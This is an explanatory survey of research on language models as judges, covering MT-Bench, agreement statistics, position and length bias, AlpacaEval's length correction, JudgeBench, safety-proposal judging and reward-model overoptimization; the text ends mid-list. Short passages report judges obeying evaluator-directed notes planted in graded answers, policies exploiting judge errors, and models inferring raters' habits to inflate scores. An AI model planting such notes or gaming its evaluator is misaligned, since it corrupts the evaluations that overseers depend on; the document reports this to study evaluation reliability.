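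Zheng and colleagues wanted a new test because multiple-choice exams hardly distinguished a base model from a chatbot that people strongly preferred. In one example, a user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three ways this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B both answer the first question correctly, that the money supply increases. For the second, LLaMA's answer repeats "increasing the money supply" in slightly different words, while Vicuna's covers interest rates, inflation and jobs. People notice this difference at once, but the researchers paid their voters about a dollar per question, which is too expensive for a developer testing a new version every week.

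### The 80 questions of MT-Bench

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, math and coding. Each question has a second part that builds on the first. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all 80 questions. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on a random selection of those pairs.

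In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question with two answers and picks one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 15 pairs for 6 models to 4,950 for 100. In single-answer grading, the judge gives each answer a mark out of 10. This requires far fewer judgements, but it can miss small differences, and the marks may shift if a newer model replaces the judge. In either format, the evaluator can also give the judge a reference answer to compare the answers with.

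A model's MT-Bench score is the average of its 160 marks, two for each question. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added these scores to a public leaderboard, next to exam results and ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer.

A model's MT-Bench score could rise a lot without the model gaining much knowledge. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on only 3,000 conversations raised its score from 2.74 to 5.95, while its result on a broad multiple-choice exam rose from 35% to 37%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. Gudibande and colleagues had found much the same with models trained on ChatGPT's answers.

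### What an agreement figure counts

The main finding was that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. "Agreement" here means the probability that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and one of the voters, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The result depends heavily on what happens to ties. These are the figures for the first part of each question:

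| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |

In the first row, a verdict can be A, B or a tie, and GPT-4's verdict counts as a tie if it changed when the order of the two answers was swapped. The second row includes only the comparisons in which both judges named a winner. This excludes 36% of the comparisons judged by both GPT-4 and a person, presumably including many of the closest ones.

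GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, which can happen even if it is no better a judge than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees (33%), but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters (67%). A judge can therefore beat the human figure by usually siding with the majority. With ties excluded, individual voters agreed with the majority about 90% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the upper limit for any judge.

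The agreement rate also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates, and nearly 100% when one model was far better. Including a weak model such as LLaMA-13B therefore raises the average. Developers mostly need to compare models of similar quality, where the judge is least reliable.

Some agreement is also luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

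κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, the best judge matched human graders on 91.1% of verdicts, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.746. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 65%, since (0.911 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.746. Two graders would agree that often by chance if each passed 77% of answers at random.

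The human votes that GPT-4 is compared against can change too. When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have pointed out something voters had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

### Order, length and arithmetic

To measure how the order of answers affects a judge's choice, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders and made the same choice 65% of the time. It picked whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. An early version of Claude picked the first answer in 75% of cases, partly because it was labelled "Assistant A". Changing the names raised Claude's consistency from 24% to 56%. The test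 was deliberately hard, and when GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with LLaMA-13B's instead, the order changed its verdict only about 1% of the time.

Like Lee and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers in both orders, but they counted a win only if the same answer won both times. On a large test, evaluators can save money by asking once per pair and randomizing the order, so that the position bias cancels out on average. Zheng and colleagues also added three examples of good judgements to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much, and agreement with people hardly changed.

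To test for length bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 2. This result may understate GPT-4's length bias, because a list that appears twice is easy to spot.

GPT-4 was much worse at checking math. On ten math questions, each judged with the chatbots' answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6. Even then, the chatbots' answers could mislead it. One problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The answer is 19, the integers from −14 to 4, and GPT-4 got this right working alone. As a judge, it saw one chatbot answer 19 and the other count the same integers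 as 20. It repeated the miscount in its own working and chose the wrong answer. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate request, then showed it that solution as a reference, failures fell to 3 in 20.

### AlpacaEval's correction for length

By 2024, AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the baseline that other models were compared against. A model compared with itself wins 50% of the time by definition. But Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise. GPT-4's length bias was therefore large when the extra text was more than a repeated list.

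Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

Here m is the model under test, b is the baseline, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model.

- θₘ − θ_b is the difference in general strength between the two models.
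- ΔL is how much longer m's answer is than b's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off at 1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from becoming longer still. The number φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict.
- γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψₘ − ψ_b allows the two models to cope differently with difficult instructions.

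After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions. Suppose a model is a little weaker than the baseline, so that θₘ − θ_b = −0.5, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. With φ = 1 and no effect of difficulty, the length term is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. The raw win rate is σ(−0.5 + 0.76) ≈ 56%, and the corrected rate is σ(−0.5) ≈ 38%.

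The correction changed real results by similar amounts:

| | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to give detail | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, version of June 2023 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, trained with DPO, best of 16 answers | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Before the correction, Snorkel's model had more than twice GPT-4's win rate, and its answers were more than twice as long. The correction made their win rates equal. Open models with preference training generally fell the most places in the ranking.

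A rank correlation of 1 would mean that AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena put the models in the same order. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98, measured on 38 models, had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena only a "silver standard", because its voters may also judge by surface features.

The formula treats useful length and padding alike, so the correction removes too much when a longer answer is better because it contains more. Developers could also exploit the correction by truncating their weaker answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving only the strongest ones whole. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%, because the formula attributed the losses to the answers' short length. A penalty on large values of φ brought the corrected rate down to 12.2%.

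Later judges still have a length bias. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested judges on pairs of answers in which the wrong answer was sometimes the more elaborate one. GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 percentage points less accurate in those cases.

### What an 85% judge does to a ranking

Suppose chatbot X gives the better answer to 60 of every 100 questions and chatbot Y to the other 40. A judge picks the better answer 85% of the time, and its errors are random. X then wins 85% of the questions on which it was better and 15% of the others:

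0.85 · 60 + 0.15 · 40 = 51 + 6 = 57

X still leads Y, but by 14 points instead of 20. Random errors at this rate shrink every gap by 30%, but they change the order of a ranking only by chance. On a test of 80 questions, X has about a 10% chance of finishing behind Y, compared with 3% under a perfect judge. On 805 questions, the chance is negligible.

Now suppose Y writes longer answers and the judge's errors all favor Y. The judge still makes 15 errors per 100 questions, but each one takes a win from X and gives it to Y. X drops from 60 wins to 45 and Y rises from 40 to 55, so the weaker chatbot ranks first.

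| Questions on which X is better | X's wins, random errors | X's wins, all errors favor Y | X's wins, all errors favor X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 53.5 | 40 | 70 |
| 60 | 57 | 45 | 75 |
| 70 | 64 | 55 | 85 |

The judge is right 85% of the time in every cell of this table, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether the ranking is correct. As with biased training labels, collecting more verdicts doesn't remove the bias, so an evaluator has to check whether the wrong verdicts favor one side.

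Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 on one set of preference pairs, so six of them provided only as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. Adding five open models with different errors raised this to 3.8, but a more independent panel didn't always give the most accurate majority vote.

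### JudgeBench

Human votes are a poor standard for evaluating a judge when people can't tell which answer is correct. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argued in *JudgeBench* that a judge should first check whether a reply follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether its style is pleasing. They built a test of whether judges can identify the correct reply.

1. They collected hard questions with answers that a program can check, from college-level exams, logic puzzles, math competitions and programming contests.
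2. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the program marked every answer.
3. They kept the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly at least once and wrongly at least once, and paired a correct answer with a wrong one.

The researchers used a second model to find answers that the program had marked wrong only because of their format, and removed them, which left 350 pairs. Since the same model wrote both answers in each pair, they are similar in style, and a judge can't gain by favoring its own writing over another model's. In one pair, both answers use the same formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, but the wrong one uses the output power instead of the signal power and gets 0.79 bits instead of 0.5.

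Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. Tan and colleagues give 50% as the score for random guessing, which is right for a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps its answer when the order is reversed. A judge that guessed again each time would score 25%, so the early scores were somewhat better than they look beside the 50% baseline.

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
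|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025 paper) | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 paper) | 64.3% |
| o1-preview (2025 paper) | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort (2025 paper) | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning (November 2026) | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning (November 2026) | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning (November 2026) | 94.7% |

The 2026 scores come from Subramanian, who averaged results over the two orders instead of counting every contradiction as a failure. This scoring is more lenient, but it can't explain a rise from 57% to 95%. Models that reason before they answer did best in both years.

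Tan and colleagues also had four of the models answer the questions themselves. GPT-4o was right 54.6% of the time, almost the same as its 56.6% as a judge, and the two scores were even closer for Claude and Llama. This supports Sharma and colleagues' doubt about whether judging is easier for models than answering. The difference varied by subject, though. GPT-4o was better at judging math than at doing it, but it solved 74% of the coding problems and judged only 60% of them correctly.

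Judges improved far less at matching human votes. On 313 pairs from MT-Bench, GPT-5.6 without reasoning agreed with people 83.1% of the time, about the same as GPT-4 in 2023. An open model with only 4 billion parameters agreed 81.5% of the time, although it scored 65.6% on JudgeBench. People agree with each other only about 81% of the time on such pairs, so we can't use their votes to tell an adequate judge from an excellent one.

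Reference answers still help models judge more accurately. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which cheaply return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. Without a reference answer, they scored between 67% and 85% on JudgeBench. With a short one from GPT-5.6, eleven scored above 90%. The same reference can be used to judge many answers to a question. Choosing the best of 16 answers this way cost about half a cent, compared with eight cents when GPT-5.6 reasoned about each answer.

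Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared the decision model JEV with GPT-6 Astra, which tied for the best JudgeBench score among the 17 judges they tested. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 when the text contained enough information to decide the verdict, for example when checking an answer against supplied evidence. It fell 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, math and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer. Its confidence was usually lower on these tasks, so the researchers accepted its confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price.

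A high score on JudgeBench doesn't guarantee good judgement elsewhere. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite wrong answers to add features that might sway a judge, such as the appearance of novelty. Four of five strong models did no better than chance on the resulting harder test, though the judges of late 2026 might do better. In *AgentJudgeBench*, every judge, whatever its size, levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy without a reference answer on hard tasks that require an AI agent to use a series of software tools.

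Some judges also follow instructions placed in the answers they are judging. Subramanian took wrong answers and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed at most 2.3% of the GPT and Claude judges' correct verdicts, but 49% of one decision model's and 77% of the 4-billion-parameter model's.

### Grading against written criteria

A judge told only to pick the better answer has to supply its own criteria. Several evaluations in 2026 instead used rubrics (written lists of criteria) and had the judge grade answers against them.

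*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 summaries that Google's AI Overviews feature gave in response to medical questions, using criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The median summary had 12 criteria. About 70% of the criteria described something the summary should contain, and the rest described something it should avoid. GPT-4.1 checked each criterion in a separate request, for a total of 41,180 requests.

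To validate the judge, the researchers compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with 6,200 grades that physicians had given to other answers. Its macro-F1 was 0.707, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "not met". If physicians mark 80% of criteria as met, a judge that marks all of them as met has 80% raw agreement but a macro-F1 of only 0.44, because it never identifies a criterion that an answer fails. Part of GPT-4.1's shortfall must come from disagreement among the physicians, since no judge can match two physicians who grade the same answer differently.

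To choose a judge for *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, the researchers had three legal experts grade answers to at least 10% of the questions in each field. They picked Gemini 3 Pro from three candidates because its scores correlated best with the experts'. Correlation shows whether a judge ranks answers as the experts do, but not whether it is equally strict. A judge that scored every answer 20 points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. Strictness can vary a lot between judges. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientists' requests, 61.1% of the strictest judge's scores were below acceptable, compared with 38.8% of the most lenient judge's.

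Some evaluations still use human graders alongside the model. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports rubric marks from both for one of its three sets of cases. Li and colleagues used people to audit the benchmark labels, because a judge is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with a label, even if the label is the one in error. The reviewers did a blind review of every label that JEV or GPT-6 disputed in a set of 990 items. On the 69 disputed items from JudgeBench, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one.

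## Models as judges of AI safety research proposals

A program can't mark a research proposal the way it can mark the answers in JudgeBench, so someone has to read the proposal and guess whether the project would work and whether the result would matter. Some AI developers expect to hand part of their safety research to models, and models may then also choose which projects to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models' choices between proposals match those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals and was also one of the 19 judges, so not every judge was stronger than the author.

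### Building the 92 pairs

Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. For each one, it inferred a question that might have prompted the proposal, such as why defenses that score well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. It then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of grading, mostly by models, cut these to three per question. The final set had 45 questions and 135 proposals of roughly 280 words each. One proposal would test whether a model working inside a monitoring system can learn how to attack that system from side effects such as delays.

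The grading may have made the test harder for models, because Opus 4.6 had already removed many of the proposals it could identify as weak.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them scored each group of three proposals, from 1 (a typical model's idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

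Baig and colleagues found that the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons before the discussions, which is hardly better than chance. Afterwards, researchers who reported strong confidence agreed with the other discussion pair 68% of the time. Averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so the discussions themselves seem to have helped, though each figure is based on a few dozen comparisons. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalize, which an hour's conversation is less likely to settle.

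For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances. The final set has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Each label records one researcher's preference. One researcher supplied 38 of the labels and another 27, so a judge's score depends heavily on how well it matches those two researchers' preferences.

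Other researchers mostly shared that taste. In many pairs, the two proposals answered different questions and no second researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a separate score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who supplied the label. The preferred proposal got the higher score in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie, which is their estimate of human performance. That estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs the limit of ten removed. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

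### Scores close to chance

The judges read the instructions given to the researchers and predicted which proposal the labelling researcher had scored higher. Baig and colleagues averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of the proposals and over versions with and without the original question.

| Judge | Match with the labels |
|---|---|
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
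| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

Newer models didn't clearly do better. Opus 5 came out in July 2026 and scored lower than Haiku 4.5, which came out nine months earlier. The three versions of GPT-5.6 in the test, also from July, all scored 48%.

With only 92 pairs, though, luck has a large effect. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Fable 5, this is

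√(0.6 · 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051

The 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%, which is 1.96 standard errors, or 10 points, on either side of the estimate. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 pairs.

Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, getting about 55 pairs right, but this is weak evidence of ability. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so if all 19 models had been flipping coins independently, there would have been a roughly even chance of at least one doing that well.

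The pairs aren't independent either. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a judge that misreads one of them can get all ten pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, Haiku 4.5's score drops from 56% to 40%, Fable 5 scores 62%, and the estimate for researchers falls to 70%.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported than the ranking of the models. It is 17 points on the full set, with a margin of error of about 13 points if we treat the two figures as independent. The gap would no longer be statistically significant if we used the lowest estimate of human performance, 70%. Most of the other models have a wider gap with the researchers.

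A model that tends to agree with the researchers can still score below 50% by chance. On 92 pairs, a judge whose true accuracy is 55% would do so about one time in seven. The low scores of some newer models are therefore weak evidence that judgement is getting worse, though they count against the idea that each new model brings a large improvement. If a model's true accuracy were well below 50%, it would be useful, since an evaluator could reverse its choices.

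### Whether the comparison is fair

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. One of the benchmark's authors replied that a reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time at least as well as a staged discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The concession is substantial because researchers working alone agreed with each other only 53% of the time. But that figure covers all comparisons, including close ones, so it can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 60% on pairs chosen for their clear difference in quality.

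Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models couldn't search the web. Longer study might change both the labels and the models' answers. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. When it scored one proposal at a time, the same increase in effort raised its score from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

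More careful labels would still only record researchers' preferences. Nobody has carried out the 50 projects, so the test can't show whether the preferred proposals would lead to better research. A model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes be right.

### Where the judges went wrong

One fault is that the models gave too much weight to the original question. The instructions were to assess the ideas themselves, because every proposal answered its question well enough. In 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. On these pairs, Fable 5 matched the label 31% of the time with the question shown and 47% with it hidden. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by an average of 17 points, though on 18 pairs that is only about three more correct choices per model. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% with the questions shown.

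The five models also seem to have detected a quality the researchers valued, novelty, but given it little weight. Baig and colleagues asked them separately which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' novelty ratings predicted the researchers' labels, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, but had almost no connection with the models' overall preferences. Those preferences closely followed the models' importance ratings, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83, even though the importance ratings barely predicted the researchers' labels.

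If the main problem is weighting, training on researchers' preferences might help, but the student might learn the habits of particular raters. When given earlier ratings, the models often reasoned about which techniques a given researcher liked, and one described its researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3". Learning such habits can raise a model's score on this test without improving its judgement of research.

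Models do much better when they can test their guesses by experiment. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computation than the best human attempt to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The August results on research proposals didn't include Opus 5.5, so a better model may explain part of the contrast. But a model that designs experiments can also use each result to correct its guesses, which a judge of proposals can't do.

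### How many expert labels can a judge save?

A mediocre judge might still be useful alongside some expert labels. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a new model answers correctly. The judge marks a very large number of its answers, and experts check a random sample of n. The evaluator then uses the sample to correct the judge:

corrected score = S + λ · (J_all − J_sample)

S is the share of sampled answers that the experts mark as correct. J_all is the share of all answers that the judge passes, and J_sample is the share of sampled answers that it passes. If the judge passes a smaller share of the sample than of all answers, the sample was probably harder than average, so the formula raises the score. λ controls the size of this increase.

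With the best choice of λ, the evaluator needs only 1 − ρ² times as many expert labels as would be needed for the same precision without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that this saving has a limit. They assumed that every answer is either right or wrong and that the judge passes or rejects it. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, no method of correction can save more than half of the expert labels. (The judge must also do better than chance, since an evaluator could simply reverse the verdicts of a judge that was nearly always wrong.)

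For example, suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 80% of the time. In the most favorable case, the judge rejects every wrong answer, and all its errors consist of rejecting right ones. It then passes 60% of answers and rejects 40%, half of them wrongly. The calculation goes as follows:

covariance = 0.60 − 0.80 · 0.60 = 0.12

ρ² = 0.12² / (0.80 · 0.20 · 0.60 · 0.40) = 0.375

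λ = 0.12 / (0.60 · 0.40) = 0.5

With the judge, 625 expert labels are as useful as 1,000 without it, a saving of 37.5%. The saving is only 26% if the judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers. If experts mark 77% of a sample as correct and the judge passes 56% of the sample but 60% of all answers, the corrected score is 0.77 + 0.5 · (0.60 − 0.56) = 79%.

The limit exists because such a judge's rejections are unreliable. Suppose the model gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and the judge makes 20 errors. Each wrong answer the judge accepts means one fewer correct rejection and, because its errors total 20, one fewer right answer rejected by mistake. At least half of its rejections are therefore mistaken, however its errors are distributed. The saving approaches 50% only when both models are almost perfect. If each is 99% accurate, the saving is at most 49%.

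A stronger judge could save more labels, up to 75% if its verdicts on the same model's answers are right 95% of the time. The limit therefore matters most for the newest models, since there may be no better model to judge them. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that the savings were smaller than the theoretical maximum.

The same correction can estimate how often researchers would prefer one system's proposals to another's, although the theorem doesn't apply directly because proposals aren't simply right or wrong. If each system wins half the comparisons and the judge agrees with the researchers 60% of the time whichever system they prefer, ρ is 0.2 and the judge reduces the number of researcher labels needed by 4%. With 77% agreement, the reduction would be 29%.

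### Weak teachers of strong students

A judge's labels can also be used to train another model. This student may know more than the judge, and the hope is that it will learn what the judge was trying to label without learning the judge's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned that people may one day have to supervise models that are better at a task than they are, and they used small models to stand in for those people.

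1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task. This was the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labelled new examples, making its usual mistakes.
3. They trained a much stronger model on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

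If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the strong model 90% after training on correct labels, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only reproduced its teacher's answers would have a PGR of zero.

Students usually did better than their teachers, and on language tasks an extra term in the loss helped a great deal. In simplified form, the new loss is

loss = (1 − α) · (loss on the teacher's label) + α · (loss on the student's own current answer)

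Suppose the teacher labels a film review negative and the student predicts positive. With α = 0.75, the loss on that example is lowest when the student gives "positive" a probability of 75%, so the student can keep its answer. With ordinary training, where α = 0, the loss is lowest when that probability is zero. For the largest gap in size between teacher and student, the extra term raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

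The results were much weaker for reward modelling, the task most like judging proposals. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, students trained in the ordinary way recovered only about 10% of the gap. If a teacher matched researchers 60% of the time and a strong student could reach 77% with good labels, recovering 10% of the gap would bring the student to 61.7%.

A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot in its original training. If a model can already tell positive film reviews from negative ones, labels that are 80% correct may be enough for it to learn that this is the task. Copying the teacher would fit all the labels, including the 20% that are wrong, but the student would also have to learn when the teacher makes mistakes, for instance by taking sarcasm literally. A capable student can learn mistakes that regular, and Burns and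 colleagues found that long training on weak labels could make students worse. How much the student improves on the teacher also depends on how similar the two models are.

This aim differs from imitation and needs a different measure of success. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, a perfect imitator is too, and it never contradicts a label. A student that is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task has to contradict at least 10% of the labels. A developer who has only the teacher's labels can't tell whether those contradictions are corrections or new mistakes. Burns and colleagues could tell because they also had the correct labels.

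Correct labels also make weak-to-strong training convenient to automate. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this research problem to AI systems. The author who replied on LessWrong cited it as a case where a clear metric, rather than human preference, determines whether an idea was good. That author expects models to improve quickly at this kind of research, but is unsure how far the skill will carry over to problems where only human judgement is available.

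## Small judges taught by a large one, and the models trained to please them

Asking a large model for every verdict is expensive, so developers often have it judge a limited number of answers, then train a small model to predict its judgements on the rest. If the small judge also supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the large judge doesn't score any of the policy's answers during training. The policy learns to produce answers that the small judge scores highly, including any that the large judge would have scored lower.

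### Prometheus

*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin et al., 2023) estimated that using GPT-4 to grade models of four sizes on 1,000 questions could cost over $2,000. OpenAI could also change GPT-4 at any time, which would make old and new scores hard to compare. Kim and colleagues therefore trained an open judge with 13 billion parameters.

The researchers wrote 50 scoring guides, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000. One guide might cover whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each guide and five answers to each instruction, one meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 examples. The student, Llama 2 Chat, learned to read an answer together with the guide and a reference answer worth 5, then write the feedback and the score.

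On 45 answers that people had also graded, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with people's, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. With so few answers, the difference between Prometheus and GPT-4 means nothing, and the set contained no coding or math. The correlations with GPT-4's scores come from a larger sample and are less flattering:

| Test | Prometheus with GPT-4 | GPT-4 with itself |
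|---|---|---|
| Answers made like the training data, new guides | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| MT-Bench | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Flask Eval | 0.47 | 0.84 |

In the first row, the correct score is the one GPT-4 wrote the answer to match. GPT-4 often gave a different score when it graded the same answer later, while Prometheus had been trained on 100,000 answers of this kind. On the other three tests, which use real chatbots' answers to mostly shorter questions, Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4 was little more than half as high.

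The reference answer was important too. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version without one, its correlation on new guides fell from 0.85 to 0.63. Kim and colleagues suggest that with a reference, the judge doesn't have to solve the task before grading a response.

### When the input changes

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that a judge fine-tuned on a single task becomes a "task-specific classifier". Three models with different architectures gave similar verdicts after training on the same labels. As a compromise, the study suggested using the small judge for the half of cases where it is more confident and sending the rest to GPT-4.

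*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which judges had to find the step where an AI agent's work went wrong. Small Qwen models fine-tuned on the labels were right 99.7% to 100% of the time, 41 points more often than GPT-4.1. When the researchers added text that continued the task, the 8-billion-parameter judges lost 31 and 36 points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter judges lost 98 and 99. A simple classifier relying on surface cues had also scored 100% on the original records, so the judges' high scores did not show that they had checked the agent's work.

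Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured how often irrelevant cues make a judge change a correct verdict to a wrong one. They took pairs of answers that people had compared and added features such as a fake citation or a confident tone to the worse answer. They also tested cues such as the order of the answers and a claim that most people preferred the worse one. Across 12 kinds of cue, the fine-tuned judges JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2 reversed 32%, 39% and 42% of their correct verdicts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 reversed 10% to 12%.

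Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning encourages judges to rely on superficial features, but size and age probably explain part of the gap. Qwen3-8B, a general model with no special training as a judge, reversed 22% of its correct verdicts, and Selene, a fine-tuned judge of the same size, reversed 24%. Small judges aren't always this fragile, since two small reward models trained on a large, carefully filtered set of preferences reversed only 11% on the nine kinds of cue that applied to them.

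### A score that rises while quality falls

A judge's errors do more damage when a policy trains against it and learns to exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model.

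1. The gold model scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair became the preferred one. This gave 100,000 labelled pairs.
2. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a policy against a small reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by having the small model pick the best of n answers.
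4. The gold model scored the results.

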